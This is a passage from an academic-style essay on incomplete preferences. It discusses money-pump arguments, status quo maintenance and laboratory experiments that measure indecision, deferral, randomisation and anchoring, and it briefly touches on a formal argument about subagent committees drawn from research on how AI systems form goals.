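3. B with no fee
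4. B with a $10 fee

She knows all this at the start, so she works backwards. At the fourth offer, she can't rank A against B with a fee, so she might choose either. At the third, she can take B for certain or go on and end up with either A or B with a fee. She doesn't rank A above B, and B with a fee is worse than B, so the cautious choice is to accept B. At the second, she is therefore choosing between A with a $20 fee and B. She can't rank these either, so she might accept the fee. At the first, she can pay $10 or go on and risk paying $20, and going on can't lead to anything she ranks above paying $10. The cautious choice is to pay the $10, so she ends up paying for a flat she could have kept for nothing.

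A tenant who follows status quo maintenance avoids this. She refuses the first two offers because they are worse than A, and the last two because she doesn't rank them above A. If she knows she will follow the rule, she can predict that she will keep A at the fourth offer, so she has no reason to pay $10 at the first.

Gustafsson says his argument also applies to people who are certain how they will break ties. It would not be irrational for the tenant to take B with a fee at the fourth offer, since she doesn't prefer A. He argues that whether an earlier choice is rational cannot depend on what she will actually do later, so she must still guard against that outcome. He concedes that his argument would fail if it were irrational for her to break her own rule. But such irrationality would conflict with separability, a principle he relies on, which says that only the options still open should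 matter to a choice. He also rejects the idea that people can escape money pumps by resolving to stick to a plan.

His conclusion is hard to accept when the tenant really is certain, because she would be paying $10 to protect herself from a choice she knows she won't make. Status quo maintenance is also easier for her to follow than a plan, because she only needs to know which flat she has now. But Gustafsson can fairly ask why having A should count in its favour when she doesn't think it is better than B.

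Mandler and Gustafsson disagree largely about what a theory of rationality should assess. Mandler asks whether people with gaps in their preferences have a way of choosing that protects them from harm, and for this money pump they do. Gustafsson asks whether reason alone, applied to one choice at a time, would prevent the harm, and a rule that works in practice doesn't show that it would.

### A choice with no status quo

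Bradley's *Pick the sugar* describes a puzzle by the philosopher Brian Hedden as a choice between a safari and a scuba-diving holiday, where you don't yet have either one to keep. You can't rank the two, and adding $50 to either would not change that. On Monday you put $50 in one of two boxes, one with the safari tickets and the other with the scuba tickets. On Tuesday you take one of the boxes.

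Suppose you put the money with the safari tickets. On Tuesday you must choose between the safari with $50 and scuba diving without the money, and you rank neither above the other. Taking the scuba tickets therefore seems acceptable. But you could have put the money with the scuba tickets on Monday, so you would be giving up $50 for nothing.

Status quo maintenance is no help unless you already think of one of the boxes as yours. You need some other link between the two days. Bradley sets out three claims that can't all be true:

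- A person's preferences can have gaps.
- An option is acceptable if the person prefers nothing else available to it.
- Taking the box without the money is unacceptable.

Some philosophers give up the first claim. Bradley gives up the second, and argues that people can have gaps in their preferences and still act consistently over time. Hedden seems to give up the last, so that taking the other box is not irrational.

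One way to do this is to make a plan on Monday and keep to it. Bradley discusses several objections. Adam Elga finds it odd that having a plan could rule out taking the scuba tickets when someone who faced the same two options without a plan could take them. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson ask what it would mean to choose against your preferences to carry out a plan. Martin Peterson points out that you might not know on Monday what you will have to choose on Tuesday, although Bradley gives this objection little weight.

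Another approach, which Bradley attributes to Sarah Moss among others, is to identify with one way of filling the gaps in your preferences and keep using it. If you put the $50 with the safari tickets because you are treating the safari as at least as good as scuba diving, then the safari with $50 counts as better on Tuesday. Following precedents works in much the same way. Bradley's own solution builds on a suggestion by Ruth Chang, and he concludes that what a person may rationally choose depends on their preferences in a subtler way than philosophers usually assume.

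The puzzle shows that Mandler's rule can't be a complete guide for people with gaps in their preferences, though it doesn't show that they must lose money. Someone with no current option to keep needs a plan, a precedent or some other way to make their choices consistent over time.

### Would it be better to fill the gaps in advance?

Research on how AI systems might form goals raises a further objection, which applies equally to people. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, compare a person with gaps in their preferences to a committee whose members each have a complete ranking. If every member can veto a swap, the committee keeps the status quo whenever its members disagree. Wentworth had earlier argued that nobody could exploit such a committee. He and Lorell now argue that its members would do better to make a deal in advance, and that this would fill the gaps.

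Suppose a coin toss will give the tenant either A or B. If she gets A, she can swap it for D, which scores (2, 8). If she gets B, she can swap it for E, which scores (8, 2). At a weight of 0.3, D is much better than A, but at 0.7 it is slightly worse. The same is true of E and B with the weights reversed. Under status quo maintenance, she refuses either swap. Before the toss, though, she could choose among four plans.

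| Plan | Average score at weight 0.3 | At weight 0.5 | At weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Accept both swaps | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Accept only D for A | 5.15 | 4.25 | 3.35 |
| Accept only E for B | 3.35 | 4.25 | 5.15 |

Accepting both swaps is better on average than refusing both, whichever weight she uses, because before the toss she risks a small loss for an equal chance of a large gain. Status quo maintenance leads her to refuse both, which is the only plan that another plan beats at every weight.

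Petersen (2023) replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, with supporting theorems, that gaps do not force anyone into a dominated strategy, meaning one worse than another available strategy. A reply to Wentworth and Lorell under *Why Not Subagents?* makes the related point that they considered only one rule for choosing with gaps, a short-sighted veto. The tenant could instead look at the whole set of plans, drop any that another plan beats at every weight, and pick freely among the rest. She would drop the plan of refusing both swaps and keep the other three.

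A critic of Petersen's proposal thought that it still filled all the gaps in the tenant's preferences, only at the start. The objection has some merit, because each of the three remaining plans is what a tenant with one fixed weight would choose. Such a tenant would accept both swaps at weights between 1/3 and 2/3, only D for A at lower weights, and only E for B at higher ones. So once the tenant with incomplete preferences has picked a plan, she acts as if she had a complete ranking.

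But until she picks one, her preferences are still incomplete. If D improved slightly, to (2, 8.1), accepting only E for B would still be a reasonable plan, because no other plan would beat it at every weight. A tenant with complete preferences who had been exactly indifferent between that plan and accepting both swaps would no longer be indifferent. Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right that a good plan can look like one made by someone with complete preferences, but this doesn't show that the person's preferences are complete.

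The example is still a problem for status quo maintenance. Mandler could answer that the tenant isn't harmed after the coin has landed, because if she has A and refuses D, she keeps a flat that she doesn't rank below D. The harm is visible only before the toss, when she compares whole plans. This is a reasonable answer for a single swap that nobody could have foreseen. It is less convincing for someone who will get many such offers over the years, because always refusing large gains that come with small losses is likely to leave them worse off by every standard they consider reasonable.

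### Valuing what is already there

Some philosophers defend status quo bias without appealing to gaps in people's preferences. They hold that people can reasonably prefer something partly because it is the status quo. People may think that a valuable thing that already exists deserves to be kept, even if something equally good or slightly better could replace it. A family might feel this way about its house, or a town's residents about an old wood.

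This looks like a preference that changes with ownership. Mandler's complaint that such preferences turn one person into many has less force here, because the family can hold the same values throughout, including that of preserving good things they already have. They can use those values to judge whether a swap made them better or worse off.

Offering a small improvement would help to distinguish this motive from a gap in preferences. Under status quo maintenance, the tenant always leaves A for A+ if moving is free, whereas a tenant who is attached to A may refuse. Similarly, an experimenter could offer to swap students' mugs for identical ones plus ten cents. Students who simply can't put a price on a mug should accept, since they would have the same kind of mug and slightly more money. Those who value their own mug because it is already theirs might refuse, although some students would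 refuse just because ten cents isn't worth the trouble. This kind of attachment is more plausible for a home of twenty years than for a mug received ten minutes earlier.

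## What happens when experiments let people say they cannot decide?

Waiting, asking a high price and keeping what one has are all indirect signs of a gap in preferences, and each has other possible causes. Experimenters can instead ask people directly whether they can rank two options, but the answers depend heavily on their consequences. Nielsen and Rigotti describe two earlier attempts. In the 1980s, Cohen, Jaffray and Said let people answer "I do not know" when comparing a sum of money with a gamble, and the experimenter then chose for them. About 10 per cent of people showed indecision. In 2015, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer let people say that they were unsure at some prices, but still made them name a single switching point that determined their payment. In that study, 87 per cent were unsure about at least one price.

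Neither figure is a good measure of gaps in people's preferences. In the first case, people who could not rank the options might have picked one just to avoid having the decision made for them. In the second, people earned the same however wide a range they gave, so they had no reason to report it carefully. Later experimenters have looked for ways to attach consequences to abstaining without giving people a reason to abstain other than being unable to decide.

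### Leaving a question out of the estimate

Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 639 people online for their main experiment. Each gamble paid one sum if Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another sum if it was not. One reference gamble paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and a second paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. Participants compared each of these with 25 gambles. They could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

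The researchers did not pay people for the gambles they picked here. They explained that an algorithm would learn from the answers which gambles a person liked, and would then choose for that person in a question they had never seen. In one version it worked like this:

1. The algorithm took every answer that stated a ranking or a tie, and ignored every "don't know".
2. It found the degree of risk aversion that best fitted those answers.
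3. It used this to predict whether the person would prefer $14 or $2 to $9 or $5, with the higher sum in each case paid if the word was not a verb. The person received the predicted gamble.

Participants have a reason to state a ranking they know, because it makes the prediction more accurate, and to skip a question when they don't know their ranking, because a guess could make the prediction less accurate. The incentive is weak, though, because only one participant in ten could receive a bonus and a single answer out of 50 will rarely change the prediction. Someone with odd beliefs about the algorithm might even gain by misreporting. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that their method does not guarantee truthful answers in theory, but the answers were almost identical under a second algorithm with quite different incentives.

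In the main sample, 39 per cent of people skipped at least one comparison, but they skipped only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. Those who skipped any skipped 3.3 on average, and nobody skipped more than 17. If everyone had been equally likely to skip, the same number of skips would have involved nearly three quarters of the participants, so some people were much more likely to skip than others. They may have had more gaps in their preferences, or they may just have been more willing to admit to them. Women skipped more often than men, which fits either explanation. When the researchers showed everyone the statistical details of the payment rule, 31 per cent skipped instead of 41 per cent, a difference just short of statistical significance.

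People seemed to distinguish a gap in their preferences from a tie. When they compared a reference gamble with itself, 93 per cent called it a tie and fewer than 1 per cent skipped. The gambles they skipped also differed more from the reference gamble than the ones they called equal. When each gamble's two payoffs are plotted on a graph, the skipped gambles were on average 6.3 dollars from the first reference gamble and the tied ones 4.7 dollars. For the second reference gamble, the averages were 9.2 and 6.0 dollars. People apparently found it harder to weigh a large loss in one payoff against a large gain in the other than to weigh small differences.

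Another check suggests that people did not skip at random, but it doesn't show that skipping meant something different from a tie. If a person can't rank a gamble against the reference, then any gamble that pays more in both cases shouldn't rank below the reference. When people gave a firm ranking of such a better gamble, they put it above the reference 87 per cent of the time. When they had called the original gamble a tie instead of skipping it, the figure was 89 per cent.

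Most of the gaps seem to come from unsettled tastes. About half of the participants were unsure how likely a verb was, and 43 per cent of them skipped something, compared with 36 per cent of those who were sure. In a further experiment, about 300 new people learned the exact probability, and 37 per cent still skipped at least once. Because they knew the odds, they were presumably undecided about how much risk to take.

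A separate group of 200 people faced harder questions, and their figure was much higher, at 76 per cent. Some payoffs were unknown amounts, x and y, each between $0 and $20. When both gambles paid $14 if the word was not a verb, but if it was, one paid x and the other y, 36 per cent said they couldn't rank them. About half skipped two pairs with payoffs also written as algebra. In one of these, both gambles paid $5 if the word was not a verb. If it was, one paid 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1) dollars and the other 8 − y + 3x − (2 × 3). With some effort a person could work out that the first pays more whenever y is less than 2x + 2, but they still wouldn't know whether y was that low.

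This was a sensible test of whether people would skip a question they could not answer. It provides little evidence of how common gaps in preferences are, because people with a complete ranking of sums of money would also skip if they didn't know which sums were on offer. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that gaps will be more common in complicated choices than in their simple gambles. That is plausible, but this result doesn't establish it.

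### Are changed answers a sign of hidden gaps?

The same participants also made all the comparisons without the option to skip or declare a tie. This time the researchers paid them in the usual way, by drawing one choice and giving them the gamble they had picked. When people had firmly ranked two gambles while free to skip, they now picked the lower-ranked one 14 per cent of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti call this "indirectly revealed" incompleteness. On this measure, 95 per cent of people had at least one gap in their preferences, and only 2 per cent neither skipped a question nor changed a firm answer.

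The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because each person had about 45 firm answers that could change. If everyone had a complete ranking but slips reversed one answer in 15, about 95 per cent of people would still show at least one reversal. Slips were common even where gaps in a ranking were impossible. In a few pairs, one gamble paid more whether or not the word was a verb, yet people ranked it higher only 89 per cent of the time. Uncertainty about risk or about the word of the day cannot explain the other 11 per cent.

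The best evidence that reversals reflect gaps in people's preferences is that more people changed their answers on the pairs that more people skipped, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. However, noise could produce the same correlation. Someone with a complete ranking but shaky judgement will change their answer most often when two gambles are almost equally good, and may well skip those pairs too. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that their data can't separate gaps from random variation in people's choices.

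Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. Because everyone compared each gamble with both reference gambles, and the reference gambles with each other, three answers could form a cycle. Violations of transitivity made up 4.0 per cent of forced choices. When people could skip, they made up 1.7 per cent of firm rankings, or 3.3 per cent if ties count as well. We would expect this if people pick haphazardly when forced to choose between gambles they cannot rank.

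Gaps in people's preferences can explain only a small part of the violations under forced choice. Of these violations, 29 per cent involved a pair that the same person had skipped or called a tie, and Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that ties and gaps explain about a third. But 22 per cent of the consistent sets of answers also involved such a pair, so the excess is only seven percentage points. Ties, which are not gaps, were also more common than skips. Most of the violations came entirely from pairs that people had said they could rank.

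### Paying to put off a choice

Charging a small fee for abstaining also makes it easier to interpret, since people shouldn't pay to avoid a choice they find easy. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) used five headsets that cost about the same but had different strengths. One, for example, was wireless but came from a little-known brand. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, people saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now".

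At the end, each person made a final choice from one menu drawn at random, and one person in four won the headset they chose. The rules gave people a reason to take their first answers seriously:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Money each person started with | £7 | £8 |
| Winner's cost for having deferred | £1 | £0.50 |
| Winner's cost for changing a choice | £4 | £6 |
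| Could try the headsets before the final choice | Yes | No |

Of the 154 people who were free to defer, 35 per cent did so at least once, and those people deferred at almost half of their menus. Overall, the group deferred at about one menu in six. People deferred about as often in the second experiment, where waiting taught them nothing new about the headsets, so the chance to try the headsets was not the main reason they paid to defer.

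The researchers then compared how well two rules fitted each person's choices and deferrals together. One was a complete ranking, and the other was dominant choice, Gerasimou's rule of deferring unless one option is clearly best. Dominant choice fitted better for 81 per cent of those who deferred, and fitted 30 per cent of them perfectly. One participant, for instance, had two favourite headsets and chose either favourite when it appeared with two inferior ones, but deferred whenever both favourites were on the menu, much as Schelling did with the encyclopedias.

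This comparison was not very demanding, however. Its complete-ranking model assumed that people never defer, so every deferral counted as an error against that model. The researchers did not include a rival model in which people defer because they are tired or dislike deciding. People were also no more likely to defer when choosing from five headsets than from two, although dominant choice generally predicts more deferral as menus grow. This is evidence against dominant choice as a description of the whole group, but not against incomplete preferences in general.

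There is also evidence that many people deferred for some other reason. In the first experiment, 58 people deferred even when the menu contained only one headset, so they had nothing to compare. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them, which left 86 people in the group that could defer. The main findings hold with these people included, but it is worrying that so many would pay for nothing. Perhaps the fee was too small to matter. In the second experiment, deferring cost 50p only if the person won and that menu came up, a 1 in 104 chance, so the average cost was about half a penny.

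A person who has a ranking but hasn't worked it out yet could also have good reason to defer. She could pay 50p to think about the headsets until the end of the session and avoid a £6 charge for changing her mind. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (*Difficult Decisions*, 2025) raise this objection and add that people may have unstable preferences or like keeping their options open.

Of the people who were free to defer, 71 per cent never contradicted themselves, compared with 57 per cent of those who had to choose every time. The difference was significant only when the researchers combined the two experiments. It also arose partly because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Someone choosing at random from only the menus where people who could defer made a choice would have looked consistent about 10 per cent of the time, but almost never if choosing at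 random from all 26 menus. Subtracting these figures, as the researchers do in one of their comparisons, shrinks the gap from 14 percentage points to four. A third experiment, which used pairs of money gambles instead of headsets, found no significant overall difference in consistency between the two groups.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues got a clearer result from a personality questionnaire. They asked all participants how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I delay deciding", and compared the most indecisive third with the least indecisive third.

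| Share who never contradicted themselves | Least indecisive third | Most indecisive third |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose every time | 70% | 47% |
| Could defer | 72% | 78% |

Being forced to choose seems to have hurt only people who generally find decisions hard. Gaps in their preferences would explain this, but so would being slower to find a ranking they did have. The second explanation fits with the forced group becoming more consistent as the session went on.

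### Handing the choice to chance

People can also avoid a choice by tossing a coin. In a 2017 study, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same question several times and found that about 70 per cent gave different answers. Many would pay a small amount to have the choice made at random. In later work they gave people a list of pairs of gambles, in which one gamble stayed the same and the other changed from row to row. In each row, people could either pick one gamble or set the probability of getting each. Between 50 and 75 per cent randomised in several consecutive rows.

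Exact indifference can't explain randomising in several rows. If each row makes one option slightly better than in the row above, the two can be exactly equal in one row at most. The list is therefore a version of the small-improvement test, and someone with a gap in their preferences might randomise over several rows. But people with complete rankings may also like to randomise. If the tenant judges each option by its lowest score, flats A and B are worth only 2.9 each, while a coin toss between them has an average score of 3.5 at every weight. She strictly prefers the toss, and would even pay for it, because it protects her against having picked the wrong flat.

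In an experiment published in 2019, Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl asked people to choose between a gamble with known odds and one with unknown odds, or to leave the choice to chance. Both gambles had the same two possible payouts. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that half of the participants left the choice to chance more than once. In a follow-up experiment, half of those who did so repeatedly were never willing to pay a small amount for it, and about a third always were. Cettolin and Riedl concluded that those who refused to pay behaved as Bewley's theory of unsettled beliefs predicts, and that those who always paid liked randomising.

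About a quarter of all participants mixed repeatedly but never paid, if people mixed as often in the follow-up as in the first experiment. The test doesn't sort people perfectly. Someone who only slightly likes chance would refuse to pay the fee. And a tenant who can't rank flats A and B could pay a small fee for the toss without going against her preferences, because the fee lowers the toss's score to slightly below 3.5, which is still better than A at some weights and worse at others. Some of the people who always paid may therefore also have had gaps in their preferences.

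Halevy and colleagues tried to separate the explanations without charging a fee. In each of 12 rounds, 218 people saw two shapes and could bet on which was larger. They answered three questions:

1. How high must the known chance of winning a lottery be before you would take it instead of a bet on the left shape?
2. How high must it be before you would take it instead of a bet on the right shape?
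3. Would you rather bet on the left shape, bet on the right shape, or leave it to chance with odds that you set?

For the first two questions, people could give a single figure or a range. If the lottery's chance fell within the range, they got the lottery or the bet with equal probability. People with one definite belief should give two single figures that add up to 100 per cent, such as 60 and 40. People who like to hedge can give ranges, but only in certain combinations. Giving 45 to 55 per cent for both bets and then splitting the third choice evenly is inconsistent with even very general theories of hedging with a complete ranking.

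People left the third choice at least partly to chance in 63 per cent of rounds. In 32 per cent of those rounds they were apparently indifferent, because they had valued both bets at exactly 50 per cent. A liking for hedging could explain another 38 per cent. Neither indifference nor hedging could explain the remaining 30 per cent, which the researchers attribute to gaps in people's preferences. Over the whole experiment, 73 per cent of people gave at least one set of answers that fits no complete ranking in this broad class, and 42 per cent did so in three or more rounds.

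Halevy and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound, because people with gaps in their preferences may happen to give answers that fit a complete ranking. Mistakes could instead make the figure too high. Among people who got three easy rounds right, 62 per cent broke the limits at least once in the other rounds, so careless participants account for some, but not most, of the total. The typical violation was also too large to be a small slip.

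Stronger evidence comes from two pairs of shapes, one of squares and one of rectangles. People answered very differently for the two pairs, even though the difference in area was almost the same and they bet correctly about equally often (58 per cent of the time for the squares and 55 per cent for the rectangles).

| | Squares | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Valued both bets at exactly 50% | 50% | 18% |
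| Gave a range for at least one bet | 32% | 54% |
| Gave answers that no complete ranking in the class allows | 19% | 28% |

People can compare two squares by looking at one side of each, but one rectangle can be wider while another is taller, just as one flat can have more space and another a better location. People who found the squares too close to call tended to treat the bets as equal, but with rectangles they were more likely to give a range. Ordinary error doesn't explain this difference, because the pairs were equally difficult.

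These are gaps in belief, however, rather than preference. Everyone in the experiment wanted to win the money, and a ruler would have shown which shape was larger. No measurement can settle how much location should count for the tenant. Also, not all experiments on randomising find many gaps. One designed to distinguish the main explanations of mixing attributed most of it to randomness in how people choose, and only a small share to hedging or incomplete preferences.

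### Selecting several options at once

If people may select more than one option, a gap in their preferences and a tie can lead to different choices. The tenant might select both flat A and flat B, since neither ranks above the other. Someone who thinks the flats are exactly equal might also select both. If A+, an improved version of A, is then added, the tenant selects A+ and B, but the person who thought A and B were equal selects only A+.

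*Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports an experiment with 282 people and 50 menus. There were six options in all, each a pair of £10 gift cards. People could select as many options as they liked from each menu, and some could also defer for a small fee. At the end, the experimenter drew one menu. People who had selected only some of its options made a final choice, and lost money if they switched to one they had not selected. People who had selected every option received one at random, so anyone who preferred some options to others had a reason not to select them all.

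A complete ranking best fitted 35 per cent of people, and a ranking with gaps best fitted 21 per cent. Nearly two thirds of those with gaps also had ties, which the method could distinguish from gaps. Another 10 per cent seemed either to settle for anything good enough or to like randomising. About a third fitted none of these patterns. As in the headset experiments, people were more consistent when they could defer.

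A model that allows gaps has an advantage in such a comparison because it has more ways to fit the data. Six options have 4,683 possible complete rankings, counting ties, and 209,527 transitive rankings if gaps are also allowed. Some of the 21 per cent may therefore be people with complete rankings whose mistakes happened to look like gaps.

In another experiment of this kind, however, allowing for incomplete preferences did not help explain people's choices. People chose among four paid tasks and could again select several. The researchers could recover the full pattern of acceptable options for 18 per cent of them and narrow it down for another 40 per cent. Complete and transitive preferences could account for 40 per cent of the observed choices. Neither incomplete preferences nor a model in which people overlook very small differences could account for any more. Four tasks offer few chances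 to detect incomplete preferences, and people may have clear views about which tasks they dislike. Still, the result suggests that inconsistent choices are often not a sign of incomplete preferences.

### How common do gaps look?

An experimenter needs a different check to distinguish a gap in preferences from each of the other explanations for indecision. A small improvement to one option should settle the choice for someone who was indifferent, but someone with a gap may still be unable to decide. Pairs in which one option is plainly better show how often people make mistakes, because nobody has a reason to be unsure about them. A small fee for tossing a coin identifies many of the people who like to randomise. The estimates below differ so much partly because each experiment used only some of these checks.

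| Possible sign of a gap | Share of people who showed it | Share of choices | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping a comparison of gambles (Nielsen and Rigotti) | 39% | 3% | Readiness to admit doubt |
| Reversing a firm answer when forced to choose (Nielsen and Rigotti) | 95% | 14% | Slips |
| Paying to defer (Costa-Gomes and colleagues) | 35% | about 17% | Wanting time to think, or disliking decisions |
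| Randomising repeatedly but never paying to (Cettolin and Riedl) | about 25% | – | A faint liking for chance |
| Randomising over several rows of a list (Agranov and Ortoleva) | 50–75% | – | Hedging |
| Bets that no complete ranking in a broad class allows (Halevy and colleagues) | 73% | about 21% | Slips |
| Choices that best fit a ranking with gaps (Gerasimou) | 21% | – | Slips that look like gaps |

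The highest figures come from measures that mistakes or hedging can easily inflate. With the other methods, between a fifth and two fifths of people showed at least one gap in their preferences, although the questions differed and each result has rival explanations.

The share of choices matters more than the share of people for explaining everyday habits. Gaps in preferences appeared in 3 per cent of comparisons between gambles and in one headset menu in six. Both figures are far below the 79 per cent of students who would have needed a gap to explain Knetsch's swaps of mugs and chocolate bars. Unless people fail to notice most of their gaps, something else must cause much of the endowment effect. The headset figure is closer to the 17 per cent of answers that status quo bias accounted for in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaires. Gaps could be common enough to explain a good part of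 that bias if people respond to them by keeping what they have.

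## Do the gaps close with thought and practice?

Someone who has a ranking but hasn't worked it out yet may defer, skip questions and change her answers, just like someone with a gap in her preferences. Watching people over time should help to tell the two apart. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen called a gap tentative if it comes from limited information and would close with more information or thought. He called a gap assertive if it comes from "unresolved" value conflicts and would remain.

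The tenant may not know how long the journey to work takes from flat B. That gap is tentative, because she can try the journey. Or she may know everything about both flats and still have no view on how much extra space makes up for a worse location. That gap is assertive if further thought doesn't close it, but she can't be sure in advance whether it will.

Sen also pointed out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. A person with an assertive gap who has to keep choosing might pick differently each time, or she might follow her earlier choices and become consistent without learning anything about which option is better for her.

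| What an experimenter could track | Tentative gap | Assertive gap, choosing afresh each time | Assertive gap, following precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral, if people are free to defer | Falls | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Consistency, if people must choose | Rises | Stays low | Rises |
| Effect of an arbitrary first choice on later ones | Fades | None | Lasts |

### Practice without feedback

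In the headset experiments, people who had to choose from every menu became more consistent as they went along, although they learned nothing new about the headsets. Costa-Gomes and colleagues estimate that the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by 5 per cent with each new menu, or about 70 per cent over 26 menus. People who were free to defer showed no clear trend. As a result, when the researchers ignored everyone's first five decisions, the difference between the two groups in the share of fully consistent people shrank from 14 percentage points to 8.

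Deferral did not decline, however. If people had been closing tentative gaps by thinking about the headsets, those who were free to defer should have deferred less often towards the end. They had plenty of opportunity, since any two headsets appeared together on eight of the 26 menus. We would expect steady deferral in one group and growing consistency in the other if the gaps were assertive and the forced group followed precedents. But having to choose may also have made people think harder, while those who deferred could avoid the effort. A single laboratory session may be too short for them to change their minds.

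*Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) studied practice more directly. The experiment used seven lotteries, each with three possible money prizes, to make 15 menus of two to four lotteries. The 308 participants, in Britain and Germany, saw every menu five times, making 75 decisions each. They received no feedback and could avoid choosing from any menu at a small expected cost.

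In the last round, 57.5 per cent of people made choices that fitted a complete ranking without ties, nearly twice as many as in the first round. The share whose choices also fitted expected utility theory nearly doubled, to 40 per cent, and people decided faster. Yet deferral was uncommon and stable throughout, occurring mainly when no lottery was plainly better than the others or when the lotteries were complicated.

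Some of this learning must have been people making fewer mistakes. Over the five rounds, fewer people chose a lottery that was plainly worse than another, which gaps in their preferences couldn't explain. The people who started out inconsistent and became consistent also scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who stayed inconsistent. They may have been better at working out what they wanted, or just at remembering their earlier choices.

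People may also change their answers because they are indifferent between the options, which Dohmen and Gerasimou call the "indifference hypothesis". Someone who chooses lottery X over Y in one round and Y over X in the next has contradicted any ranking without ties, but she may still have a complete ranking in which X and Y are equal. About a quarter of people made choices that fitted a complete ranking across all 75 decisions, and roughly half of these had at least one tie between different lotteries.

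This approach risks explaining away every inconsistency. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that it would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Dohmen and Gerasimou limit the risk by requiring each person's ties to fit into a single ranking. If X ties with Y, for example, any lottery that ranks above X must also rank above Y.

Exact ties are also more plausible between these lotteries than between flats or films. Some pairs had the same average payout, so a person who cared only about the average would be indifferent between them. For other people, a reversal could just as well come from a gap in their preferences. Adding a few pence to one lottery would help to tell the two explanations apart, because it should end the reversals if they came from a tie.

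### A first price that sticks

Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, contrast economists' assumption that people already have preferences with the view that people construct them while choosing. They say most researchers hold a middle view, in which people construct preferences for things that are new to them. If so, something irrelevant could influence a person's first choice, and later choices could follow from that first choice.

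*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six experiments on this idea. In the first, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay for it. The students knew they might have to buy one of the products.

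Students with above-median numbers gave prices 57 to 107 per cent higher than the rest, depending on the product. The fifth with the highest numbers would pay an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, and the better of two wines more than the other. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the general level of people's prices is arbitrary but the differences between them make sense.

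In Ariely and colleagues' explanation, a person starts with a range of acceptable values, which her past choices then narrow. Suppose a student would accept any value from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. If she agrees, for whatever reason, to buy the ordinary wine for $25, then to be consistent she must value the rare wine at more than $25, although $15 would have seemed reasonable a moment earlier. Ariely and colleagues point out that a person who remembered every past choice and accepted transitivity would never violate it, even if she had no preferences to begin with.

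Most of their other experiments used an unpleasant noise, which has no market price. People heard a sample, so they knew what they were pricing, and then named the lowest payment they would accept to hear it again. In one experiment, 90 students first considered a price made from three digits of their social security number. They then priced noises of 100, 300 and 600 seconds, from shortest to longest or from longest to shortest.

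| Length of noise | Average price if it came first | Average price if it came last |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 600 seconds | $5.16 | $7.15 |

Students asked for fairly similar prices for the first noise, whether it was short or long. They then raised their price for longer noises and lowered it for shorter ones, so the order of the noises strongly affected how much they asked for the same noise.

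Another experiment, with 44 students, showed how people might settle on a price. After the first sound, 55 per cent of those offered 10 cents said they would listen again, compared with 73 per cent of those offered 90 cents, which was not a statistically significant difference. By the third sound, the figures were 41 and 82 per cent. The students had apparently started with only a vague idea of how much payment would be enough, and formed a firmer one by answering questions.

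The students' firmer prices still depended on the price they had considered first. By the third sound, every student had considered all three of the experiment's prices (10, 50 and 90 cents). But those who had started with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, and those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63. In a larger experiment with 132 people, nine rounds of practice did not narrow the gap between people who had started with different prices. Those who had started with 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, and those who had started with 10 cents asked for about 40.

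The 90 students' social security numbers made no significant difference to how they ranked the noise among annoyances such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. They may have had a settled view of how bad the noise was, and been unsure only how to express it in dollars. However, the first number people considered also affected their choices when no money was involved. People who had first considered one minute of noise as the alternative to an unpleasant drink would later put up with an average of 82 seconds of it to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

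In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec later reported three studies suggesting that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it.

### Does a random number really set people's prices?

The effect of clearly random numbers has not replicated well. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a study by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis that found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on those of lotteries. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List also reported that they could not replicate the 2003 results. But the psychology bloggers Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued that that team had misread its data and that the data were entirely consistent with the original results. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness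 of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the effects as robust in classic anchoring tasks but the evidence on preferences as inconsistent.

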